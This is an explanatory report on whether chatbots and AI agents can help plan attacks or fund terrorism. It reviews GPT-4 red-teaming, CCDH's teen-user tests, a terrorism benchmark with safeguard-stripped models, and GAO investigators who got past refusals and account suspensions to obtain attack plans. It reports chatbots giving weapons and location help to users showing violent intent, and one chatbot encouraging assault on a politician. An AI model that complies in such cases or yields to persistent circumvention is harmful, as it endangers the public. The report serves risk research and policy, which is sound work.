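# Can a connected language model enable criminal planning or fundraising for attacks?

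## What would a model have to provide to enable an attack?

A language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Many can now search the internet while composing an answer, and some can also act there, for example by filling in forms or placing orders. Since 2023, police agencies, AI companies and researchers have asked whether such a system could help someone plan and organise an attack on people, or raise money for it through donations, fraud, or a business that attracts investors.

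Much of the disagreement is about what counts as help. A model that repeats information any search engine would have found helps the user, but doesn't give them anything they couldn't already get.

### From language model to agent

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pre-training, the program predicts the next word across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, whenever a prediction is wrong. During post-training, people rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the weights again to favour the kinds of answers they preferred. The finished model can discuss almost any subject its training text covered. It also produces false statements that sound right, which researchers call hallucinations.

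A model without an internet connection can draw only on its training. ChatGPT worked this way in early 2023. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), an assessment by the European Union's police agency, lists some of the consequences: most of the training text dated from September 2021 or earlier, and the answers included no references that would let a user check them.

A connected language model can search or browse the live internet, and sometimes act there through tools. When a user asks a question, the surrounding software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from that material. The answer can then cover current prices, laws and events, and cite its sources. Connection also makes the model harder to tell apart from a search engine, since both draw on the same pages. The model adds to search by selecting and summarising the material and letting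 the user ask follow-up questions.

An agent is a connected language model that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Developers make one by giving a model a memory, tools such as a web browser, and code that lets it plan, act, look at the result and try again. Besides explaining how to register a company, as a chatbot can, an agent might complete the forms. This ability matters more for raising money than for planning violence, because fundraising consists largely of online work, such as writing to strangers or keeping a website running, while an attack on people usually ends in a physical act.

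### Safeguards, and requests that give nothing away

A provider is a company that offers a language model to users. Its safeguards are everything it does to prevent harmful use: training the model to refuse harmful requests, running automatic filters, banning accounts and having staff review suspicious conversations. Models learn to refuse mostly during post-training, while filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Providers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attempts to get around safeguards were succeeding less often by the end of 2025, but still at a relatively high rate.

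Stricter safeguards can reduce legitimate use more than misuse, a problem that *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. As an example of a clumsy filter, the paper cites OpenAI's image generator of the time, which refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

The tradeoff is sharpest for dual-use requests, which look the same whether their purpose is lawful or criminal. Someone who asks for help with a pitch to investors or an appeal for donations gives the model no reason to refuse. Some planning requests look just as harmless. To catch the rare criminal among these users, a provider needs evidence from outside the request, perhaps from earlier conversations or the police. A refusal rate measured on openly violent requests therefore doesn't cover these cases.

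Anyone can download an open-weight model, then run and alter it outside the provider's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily, that nobody can monitor misuse in the same way, and that the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them. The weaker performance of open-weight models was some reassurance for a while, but it is less so now because, according to the same report, the best of them were less than a year behind the best closed models at the end of 2025. For someone with the skill to use these models, the help available increasingly depends on what a model can do rather than on what a provider would permit.

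### The documents of 2023

The public debate took shape in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company engaged more than 50 experts to look for harmful uses, some of whom worked with an early version that had few safeguards. When deliberately probed, that version could produce "content useful for planning attacks or violence". It also answered a request about laundering money. In the examples OpenAI printed, the released version refused the requests about violence and laundering. OpenAI said it had hand-picked these examples, so they show that training could suppress such answers but not how often it did. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also warned that GPT-4 could generate advice on planning attacks.

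The card also covers early trials of GPT-4 as an agent. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, linked the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The group gave this system a cloud computing service, a little money and an account with access to a language model, then tested whether it could earn more money and set up further copies of itself. The group found the versions it tested ineffective, but it did not have the final model and could not train a model for the task. Another tester connected GPT-4 to web search and several specialised tools, and got it to complete a multi-step search for a commercially available product.

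Europol's assessment appeared on 27 March 2023. Its Innovation Lab had gathered specialists in counterterrorism, cybercrime and organised crime to see how ChatGPT behaved when they put criminal uses to it. They worked with GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free service, and later checked GPT-4, where every use they had identified still worked. Europol named terrorism among the subjects a newcomer could learn about, and terrorist financing among the activities on which a user could gather information. (Terrorist financing means raising, moving or holding money for terrorist acts, groups or individuals. It need not involve any particular attack.)

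Europol conceded that all of this information was freely available on the internet, but argued that a user who can ask ChatGPT one question after another gets an explanation fitted to what they do not yet understand, without having to search and summarise by hand. This argument is reasonable, but in 2023 the specialists did not test it by comparing people who used ChatGPT with people who used a search engine.

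These documents are out of date, because they describe models that mostly had no live connection, and agents have changed a great deal since. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, so a failure by GPT-4 in 2023 is not evidence of what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

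### Information is one ingredient

OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search tools on a set of questions about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI still concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce such a weapon, because information was only one of the "ingredients" and the others were hard to obtain. The model's answers were also often too vague to use, or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors.

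Anderljung and Hazell generalize this reasoning as what they call the Misuse Chain. An actor acquires AI capabilities and combines them with non-AI capabilities, such as materials or access. The misuse then causes harm, and society responds. Intervention is possible at every link, so they look beyond the model to export controls on materials and checks on who opens an account.

The argument applies only partly to simpler violence. OpenAI was writing about weapons whose components are scarce, and scarcity doesn't hinder an attacker who needs only ordinary things. But such an attack usually requires less specialised knowledge too, which leaves a model less to contribute. A model would have to provide whatever the particular person lacks. One person may need a workable order of steps, or feedback on the flaws in a plan. Another may need money, in an amount that depends on what the attack would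 cost. A third may need a willing accomplice, which a model can't supply by giving good advice.

### Measuring uplift

Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person achieves with the model than with the means they would otherwise have, such as a search engine. Where a task has a clear pass or fail, the arithmetic is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

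In a hypothetical experiment, twenty people attempt a planning task with a connected language model, and eight succeed. Another twenty use only a search engine, and four succeed. The success rates are 40% and 20%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. It is also correct to say that the model doubled the success rate, and headlines are more likely to describe the result that way.

The experiment is also too small to settle much. If the model made no difference and the same twelve people would have succeeded with either tool, dividing the forty at random would still put eight or more of those twelve in the model group about 15% of the time.

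A ratio alone doesn't show how many more attempts would succeed. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds without a model and two in 10,000 succeed with one. If 50 people try, the doubling adds 0.005 expected successes, or one extra success for every 200 such groups. If 100,000 people try, it adds ten. Doubling a tiny success rate may therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the number of attempts, which no laboratory experiment measures. The subtraction also treats that number as fixed, so it leaves out the harm a model would do by persuading more people to try.

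Controlled trials of uplift include a comparison group because their results would be meaningless without one. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which university students used chatbots to obtain information about dangerous pathogens. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but nobody had checked whether the chatbots did better than Google. Later studies that made this comparison had less clear-cut results.

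Pass or fail is not always the right measure, either. The formula would not count the hours that OpenAI's testers saved unless the task had a deadline. For fundraising, it makes more sense to measure the amount raised, which depends on donors' or investors' decisions as well as the quality of the advice.

### Three levels of evidence

Goldstein, at Georgetown University, and Sastry, at OpenAI, sort the evidence on malicious use into three levels. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful task even once. Performance is how well the system does the task and whether it does it better than the alternatives. Observed use is whether people are using the system that way. The table applies these questions to the two kinds of help.

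| Level | Planning an attack | Raising money |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | A tester obtains a usable plan at least once | A tester obtains a convincing appeal or business plan at least once |
| Performance | People with a model plan better than people with search alone | Campaigns or ventures that use a model bring in more than those that do not |
| Observed use | Court records or provider logs show an attacker consulting a model | Investigators trace funds to a campaign that used a model |

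Most evidence about whether such misuse is plausible comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to use a system as an adversary would. Providers can do this fairly quickly, before release. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may be incapable of the task, or a better-worded request or an added tool might have succeeded. In a covert test, investigators pose as ordinary users without telling the provider, which produces the same kind of evidence about a product already on sale, with its safeguards in place. Repeating the attempts many times gives a rate of compliance, which is more informative than a single success but doesn't show whether the answers would be more useful than the results of a web search.

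Performance tests range from written examinations for models to experiments with people. Goldstein and Sastry cite a real-world experiment in which researchers sent letters, some written by a language model and some by humans, to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often. Running an attack as an experiment would be unethical, so tests of planning usually score a written plan instead. Even if a model scores well, bad actors may not adopt it, because they may find it expensive or unreliable, or already have something that works.

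Evidence of how people have used models comes from providers' monitoring, journalism and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry want this evidence to show who used a model, for what and how often, because analysts who try to predict use often get it wrong. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publicly available encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry also give a hypothetical case in which analysts prepare for terrorists to ask a model about chemistry, but the terrorists use it for logistics.

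A result at one level does not establish the next. A model that once produced a plan may be no more useful for planning than a search engine, and a model that performs well in a test may have no violent users. An absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because people who misuse models try to conceal it. Even a known case may show only that an attacker consulted a chatbot, not that the attacker would have failed without it.

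## How often do chatbots help a user who appears to be planning violence?

In 2026, two non-profit organisations published studies in which testers sent many prepared requests to several models and counted how the models responded. Both studies were large enough to give rates instead of single examples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, posed as teenagers and tested popular chatbots. A London organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet put single questions to a wider range of models, including some with their safeguards removed. The studies are good evidence of how readily the models answered, but weaker evidence of how much the answers would help an attacker.

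### Ten chatbots and a teenage user

CCDH ran its study with the broadcaster CNN and published it on 11 March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the researchers created two accounts for 13-year-old users, in the United States and Ireland. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* adds that the fictional users were boys and that the tests covered 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The ten products were ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The last two mainly offer conversation with invented characters or companions.

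The researchers based the scenarios on kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and the European Union, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations of politicians and synagogue bombings. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, they also included clues to the user's motive, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of "incels", men who blame women for their own lack of relationships. In each conversation, the supposed teenager first seemed troubled, then asked about past attacks, and finally asked about places and weapons. The headline rates are for these final requests, so a chatbot that helped had already received several warning signs.

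The study covers 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot and four per chatbot in each scenario if they were divided evenly. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* reports that ChatGPT helped in 61%. Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika also helped in more than half. The other two chatbots, Claude and My AI, refused in 68% and 54% of responses, according to *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots combined helped the American accounts in 76% of responses and refused in 20%, and the rest were neither.

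CCDH separately recorded whether a chatbot discouraged the user from violence. To count, a response had to recognise the violent intent and warn the user about safety, morality or the law. Claude did this in 76% of its responses, often adding a crisis line number, and was the only chatbot to do so reliably. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did it occasionally, according to the report's summary, which a blog copied in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Claude discouraged users more often than it refused them, so at least 8% of its responses must have contained a warning but not a refusal.

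Character.AI was the only chatbot that encouraged the user to commit violence. It did so in seven cases, which would be about a tenth of its responses, and in one of them it suggested that he assault a politician he disliked. Encouragement differs from practical help because a person who already has all the information he needs may still be looking for approval. DeepSeek came close to encouragement when it ended a conversation about choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which suggests that it treated the user as a hobbyist despite everything earlier in the conversation.

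### What counted as help

A rate of help combines very different answers. ChatGPT gave a user who had shown an interest in school violence a map of a high school campus, and Copilot gave detailed advice about rifles after remarking that it needed to be careful. Both chatbots failed to detect what the user was apparently planning. But many schools publish campus maps on their websites, and anyone can read about rifles in a hunting magazine, so these answers would have saved a user some time but possibly given no other help.

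Perplexity, which helped most often, is built around web search and was the product most like a search engine. A search engine tested in the same way would also have returned something useful nearly every time. The 100% figure shows that Perplexity's safeguards didn't respond to the conversation, but not how much uplift Perplexity gives, because the study didn't measure what users could do without it.

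A rate of help measures how often chatbots comply, not whether their answers are accurate. A chatbot that confidently gives a wrong address has complied just as much as one that gives the right address. Language models still make things up, and these errors matter more in a plan with several steps than in an answer to one question, because each step may depend on the one before.

CCDH applied a different standard, and there is a reasonable case for it. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". That view doesn't depend on whether Google would provide the same information. An adult who heard a distressed 13-year-old talk about past massacres and then ask where to find a certain politician would not answer just because the information is public. The adult could also notice the change in the conversation and respond to the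 child, which a search engine can't do. By this standard, the study shows a real failure at most of the companies, and Claude's results show that the failure was avoidable with the technology of late 2025. The study provides little evidence on how much closer the answers would have brought the child to an attack.

It is also hard to tell from these rates how much each chatbot reacted to the warning signs. Suppose one chatbot gives directions to a politician's office in 65% of ordinary conversations and 61% of those that contain threats, while another drops from 100% to 61%. Only the second has reacted substantially, but both would get the same score in the study. Telling them apart would require a second set of conversations with the same final requests but no warning signs. That set would also identify chatbots that refuse too much. A chatbot that refused every question about schools, politicians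 or guns would get a perfect score on the threatening conversations, but it would also refuse to help a pupil with homework on gun laws.

Gizmodo called the study's insights limited in scope and statistical rigour. The sample is too small to support a fine ranking. ChatGPT helped in 61% of its 72 responses, and the usual margin of error runs from about 50% to 72%. My AI refused 54% of the time, so it helped in at most 46% of responses, with a margin from about 35% to 57%. The two ranges overlap, so the chatbots may be closer than these rates suggest. The margins also treat every response as independent, but four responses to the same scenario probably resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The gap between Perplexity and Claude, which helped in at most 32% of its responses, is far too wide for chance to explain.

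### The companies' replies, and newer models

Most of the companies that replied to CNN said, in effect, that the results were out of date. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests, according to *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*. Meta said it had put in place a "fix" but did not describe it. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses. Character.AI instead pointed to the prominent disclaimers on its platform and the fictional nature of its characters.

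The point about dates is fair, because more than two months passed between the last tests and publication, and providers change the models behind their products without changing the products' names. "ChatGPT" in *Killer Apps* means whatever OpenAI was serving to a teenager's account in the weeks of testing. But the replies address only the age of the results. A new model may be better or worse at noticing violent intent, and finding out requires repeating the test. Meta's reply is the hardest to assess, since an unspecified fix could be anything from retraining the model to blocking the phrases the researchers used. Character.AI's disclaimers are less relevant to a character that encourages a teenager to commit a real assault than they might be to a complaint that its characters mislead people.

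According to CCDH's account in *Media Monitor* (2026), Ahmed told the New York City Council in October 2026 that when OpenAI claimed a new model was safer, CCDH's testing found worse results. That was separate research, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT had become worse on the violence scenarios. Ahmed also repeated the finding that eight in ten chatbots helped to plan attacks. The tests behind that finding were almost a year old by then, and a listener could easily have mistaken it for a description of the chatbots of October 2026.

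*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recently released models would agree to persuade someone of extreme positions, including ones that lead to radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, an improvement on their older models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without the researchers needing any trick. Writing propaganda is a different task from giving practical advice, and a model that does one may refuse the other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model is safer, particularly one from Google.

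Newer models have not solved the planning problem either. In May 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got detailed attack plans out of popular chatbots in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Claude was among the products they tested. Claude did well in *Killer Apps*, but that result is also specific to when the test was run, and it concerns a user who asked a short series of questions and did not keep pressing the model to comply.

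### A benchmark for terrorism

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. Dozens exist for mathematics and programming. Tech Against Terrorism presented its self-funded Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark as the first for terrorist and violent extremist misuse in a press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026). Governments were already asking developers to submit new models for security review, but those reviews dealt mainly with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

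The organisation listed about 150 ways a terrorist could misuse AI and tested 26 of them in this first run. It put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models. Four were closed models, which users can reach only through the provider. The other 23 were open-weight models from American, Chinese, French, Canadian and Emirati developers. They ranged from small models with seven billion weights to the developers' largest. Two of these were altered versions, which the organisation included as a worst case.

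Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. The testers did not follow up, argue with a refusal or try again. They also gave the models no tools, so the results cover what a model has learned and will pass on, but not what a connected language model could look up or do. In this respect, the benchmark is less like the products people use than *Killer Apps* is. Its advantage is that the questions are the same for every model and cover far more of what a terrorist group might want to know.

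Tech Against Terrorism graded the responses itself, judging whether the model complied and, separately, whether the response gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could easily have found by searching the web. To judge uplift, the organisation had an agent run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the model's answer.

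Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused outright in 57% of responses. Another 15% were what it calls hedged compliance, meaning the answer opens with a refusal or a warning and then supplies the content. This was the largest category after full refusal. A safety test that checked only the first sentence of each answer could count these responses as refusals and report a refusal rate of 72%.

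Around a third of all responses, some 800, gave information that an attacker could use. If none of these were full refusals, then about three-quarters of the responses that were not refusals were useful to an attacker. The stated purpose of a request also changed how often models refused it, even though the technical content stayed the same.

### Strict about bombs, lax about knives

Refusal rates varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how a group keeps its activities secret) and about using agents to plan and act. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

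That explanation is plausible, and another probably applies too. Questions about homemade bombs have few innocent purposes, but hunters, cooks and collectors ask about knives, and journalists and people with violent former partners need to know how to keep their communications private. Some of the difference between 80% and a third may therefore reflect a deliberate choice about dual-use requests. But a low refusal rate for questions about improvised chemical weapons is hard to explain except as an oversight.

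Models do not necessarily help attackers most on the subjects where safeguards are weak. An attacker with a knife needs little instruction, so a model that answers every question about knives may help less than one that answers a single question about explosives. But almost any attack involves planning and secrecy, and an inexperienced person may well need advice on both. This pattern of refusals closely matches Goldstein and Sastry's imagined case, in which analysts prepare for questions about chemistry while terrorists use the model for logistics.

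The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of subjects. If half of a test's questions covered a subject that models refuse 80% of the time and half covered one they refuse a third of the time, the overall rate would be 57%. If three-quarters of the questions covered the first subject, the rate would be 68%, with no change in any model. The benchmark's 57% and its "third of responses" are averages over the 26 kinds of misuse that the organisation chose to test and over a group of mostly open-weight models, so they aren't the odds that a particular person would get help from a particular chatbot.

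About 2,500 responses from 27 models come to roughly 92 per model, which is enough to judge whether a model is generally strict or lax. But each model has only three or four responses for each kind of misuse, too few to conclude that it is strict about firearms and lax about explosives.

### Better than a search?

The benchmark comes much closer than *Killer Apps* to measuring uplift because it includes a comparison with web search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches found. The organisation judged that nine of them produced content that was both accurate and specific enough to act on.

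Those nine are the most worrying result in the benchmark, since they counter the objection that chatbots only produce confident nonsense. But each gave at least one such answer in the whole test, which could mean one answer or twenty. The organisation compared only the texts, and did not test whether people given the model got further than people given a search engine. An untrained reader may be unable to use a text even if it contains more detail than a page of search results. The comparison also depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed a page that a determined person would have found in an afternoon, the model was credited with uplift it didn't provide.

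Scoring of this kind always involves judgement, and people given the same instructions disagree. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand, faced this problem when it tested how 11 chatbots respond to people who are exploring extremist ideas or airing a grievance. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), the foundation's Mackenzie Rice explains that a model failed a conversation when a majority of the human judges failed it, because requiring unanimity would have hidden real disagreement about what should count as a failure. Judges are likely to disagree less about a request for a weapon than about a political complaint. But "usable" is also a matter of degree, and an organisation that grades its own benchmark decides how much detail is enough.

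Tech Against Terrorism describes its results as a deliberately conservative floor. This is right for persistent users, because a person who can ask again, rephrase or spread a request over a long conversation will get at least as much from a model as someone who asks once. It is less convincing for the products most people use. A test of single questions doesn't account for a provider's filters, account bans or reports to the police, so the real risk from hosted products could be higher or lower than the measured rate.

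### Open-weight and hosted models

The benchmark did not show closed models doing better than open-weight ones, even though providers have more control over closed models. Claude, which is closed, ranked safest together with Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. China's MiniMax came close behind. The two altered models and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. The test included only four closed models, so one strict or lax provider could change the comparison, and the ranking is better evidence about individual models than about the two groups. A weak model may also rank as safe partly because its answers are of little use even when it complies.

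Unlike other models, open-weight models can be altered by outsiders after release. The two altered versions had gone through abliteration, which changes a model's weights to remove most of its tendency to refuse. Outsiders had made both versions and put them on public websites for anyone to download. One complied with 89% of the benchmark's requests and the other with 100%. Abliteration can make a model perform worse in other ways, so a 100% compliance rate doesn't mean that every answer was good.

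The organisation repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the autumn, testing more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, CBS News reported in October 2026 in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Because this figure counts models rather than responses, it does not show a deterioration from July's figure of "a third of responses".

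Under the second condition, a model that almost always refuses can easily fail. Take a hypothetical model that gives a complete answer to 1% of questions about mass-casualty attacks. If the test contains 100 such questions, and each answer is independent of the others, the probability that it fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So if every model in the test refused 99 times out of 100, about three in five would still fail. A good argument for such a strict rule is that 99 refusals won't deter an attacker who needs only one answer. But under this rule, the proportion of models that fail depends heavily on the number of questions. It also depends on how many altered models the testers included, because all of those failed.

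The most informative result of the October test compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that the original scored 97 out of 100 and an altered version scored about 3. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the altered version answered them in detail. Because both versions started with the same training, nearly all of the difference must come from the loss of the safeguards. The comparison shows that a determined user can remove most of Meta's safety work, but it doesn't show that the answers were useful. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is small enough to run on a good laptop, so its knowledge is limited. The same alteration to one of the best open-weight models would matter more.

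Meta replied that it checks the safety of its models and that its rules forbid anyone to use them for harm or crime. The original model's score of 97 supports the claim about safety checks. The rules offer little protection here, because Meta can't see what somebody does with a copy on a private computer, and terms of use will not deter a person planning an attack. Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish their models, said that it regularly removes content that breaks its rules. Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised uncensored or unprotected models, and it recommended restrictions on distributing altered ones. Hugging Face warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Many of the 29,000 listings may be copies or variants of the same models, and the count doesn't show who downloads them or why. Tech Against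 Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it had tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

Meta's chatbot helped in 97% of responses in *Killer Apps*, while the company's unaltered Llama model scored 97 for safety in the October benchmark. These were different systems, and the tests also differed. The benchmark's requests were plainly harmful, and some came with an explicit statement of terrorist intent, so a developer can train a model to do well by teaching it to recognise dangerous questions. In *Killer Apps*, the final request was often one that an innocent person might make. The chatbot had to connect it with what the user had said earlier, and in late 2025 most chatbots did this badly.

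## Can a persistent user obtain a workable attack plan?

Tech Against Terrorism's testers asked each question only once, but someone set on an attack would probably try again after a refusal. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the effect of persistence. Without telling the companies, they kept prompting ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok until each had given them a plan for an attack.

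### Four products, two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes an interview in which GAO's Kevin Walsh explained that the request was unusual because the agency mostly reviews the work of government. GAO conducted the audit from December 2025 to October 2026, dated its report 16 October, and released it on 18 November.

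According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the investigators talked to experts and then chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to cause economic harm. They used usage statistics to identify the four most popular AI products as of April 2026, then randomly assigned two to each scenario. The report labels the products Platforms A to D in random order and withholds the prompts.

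Random assignment prevented the investigators from giving a product the scenario they expected it to handle worst. In a medical trial, it also creates a group of patients who don't receive the drug, but the published summary of GAO's tests describes no equivalent group who planned without AI. Each product was also tested only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports.

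### What the investigators obtained

All four products gave the investigators a method and a specific location in a major American city. Two also gave an exact date and time for the attack, and a third gave only a season. Both bombing plans included advice on avoiding police attention, and one included a timeline for the preparations. The dates in the bombing plans matched scheduled public events, which suggests that the products were looking up current information, although details of a large event might also have been in a model's training data.

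Each plan took the investigators less than 12 hours to produce. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

In every test, the products refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, and each time the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO describes as common. The published results group all three responses together, so they don't show which products suspended an account and which only refused a few requests. A suspension is a more serious obstacle than a refusal, which delays a user by a minute, because it means the provider has noticed a problem with the account and may look at it more closely.

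One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and discussed them with the agency. By its count, the model gave harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and steered the user towards something less harmful in the remaining third. If the investigators sent all of these prompts during a single 12-hour test, they averaged at least one every two and a half minutes and received about a hundred refusals. Few people using a chatbot for ordinary purposes would persist like this. A provider could treat so many refusals as a warning sign, whatever the individual requests contained.

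By the company's count, no answer was harmful, yet GAO came away with a plan. The company's thirds may be approximate, or it may have rated each answer separately while GAO rated the finished plan. Walsh told FedScoop in the same interview that the company was "almost showing off" its safeguards, but that they had failed because the investigators "got the nefarious information" they wanted. Walsh is right that, for a persistent user, the end result matters more than the proportion of refusals.

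Four successes in four tests are stronger evidence about the products as a group than about any one of them. If every product has the same probability *p* of yielding a plan to investigators like these, and the tests are independent, the probability of four successes is *p*⁴, which falls below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.47. The result would therefore be surprising if such investigators usually failed, but it is consistent with any success rate from about 50% to 100%. Each product was tested only once, and a product that yielded a plan in only one test out of five would still have a 20% chance of yielding one in a single test.

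### How GAO checked the plans

A plan can sound confident and still be nonsense, and GAO did more than most testers to check whether these plans would work. The investigators worked with experts to decide which parts they could safely check, then used research, surveillance and interviews. They consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Walsh said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

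The investigators also visited sites and found mistakes in the plans, according to Mascaro's Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). One plan had roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls. GAO still judged all four plans viable, so "viable" doesn't mean free of errors. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice a wall, but a beginner would find it harder to spot an error in technical instructions, which could ruin the attempt or injure the attacker.

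The checks show that knowledgeable people found the plans credible, which is much better evidence than a tester's own impression. But a bomb squad commander has years of training and can fill in a missing detail without noticing that it was missing. GAO's published summary describes no attempt to have a beginner follow a plan, even with harmless substitutes.

### The companies' comments

GAO invited comments from the four companies and printed their replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sent the longest reply. It did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content out of an AI system by deceiving it, and said it took the finding seriously. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. But it also told GAO that it could not verify the findings, and it objected to the comparison between the models.

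ABC News reports that GAO did share its findings with companies that asked for them, and at least one company knew enough to sort hundreds of prompts into categories. The complaint about verification is still partly valid for everyone else, who have only GAO's description and can't judge whether a plan contained dangerous detail or mostly general advice. GAO had a good reason to withhold the prompts and answers, since publishing them would have given readers the plans. Independent specialists could partly address the verification problem by reading the full transcripts in confidence and publishing their assessment.

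The design offers little basis for comparing the models. A bombing and an attack on the grid are different tasks, and two products given the same task were each tested once. GAO also concealed which product was which. Nobody can use the published results to decide whether Claude or Grok is safer.

All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models and that Google was still improving them, much as it had told CNN after *Killer Apps*. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release.

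These statements may well be true but, like the replies to CNN, they include no results from a repeated test. An improvement would be useful if it made the same attempt take 40 hours or led to an earlier suspension, even if a determined tester could still succeed eventually. GAO could measure both effects by repeating its tests under the same rules.

GAO acknowledged that providers would keep refining their safeguards, but the companies' assurances did not change its conclusion. Walsh told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. The tests support the first claim but offer little evidence that the risk is growing, since GAO tested each product once and had no earlier round for comparison.

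Claude usually recognised violent intent in *Killer Apps*, which required inferring something about the user's purpose, so Walsh went too far in also saying that this technology could not work out the morals or the cause behind a question. The GAO tests show a narrower weakness, that users can defeat this inference by concealing their purpose. People can be deceived in the same way, though they would probably become suspicious well before the three-hundredth question.

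### Whose skill made the plans?

Hassan said that a terrorist could now log on to an AI platform and leave within 12 hours with a concrete playbook for a deadly attack. The people who did this were federal investigators who had spent months preparing an audit and had consulted experts about the scenarios. They knew about common ways of getting past safeguards and could presumably tell a promising answer from a useless one. A frightened or impulsive 19-year-old might do worse than the investigators, though a technically minded one might do better.

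GAO's introduction claims that advances in generative AI are empowering less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. To test this claim, researchers would need an uplift experiment in which beginners plan with or without a chatbot and experts score the plans without knowing which group produced them. Adding experienced planners to both groups would also show how much of a good plan comes from the user. Researchers could stop at the written plan, as GAO did, so nobody would have to build anything.

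The web summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also acknowledges that the information "wasn't new", but says that the products combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim of uplift is believable because finding and organising scattered material is slow. The 12-hour figure came from the tests, but the weeks or months seem to be an estimate, since GAO describes no comparison with a planner who lacked AI.

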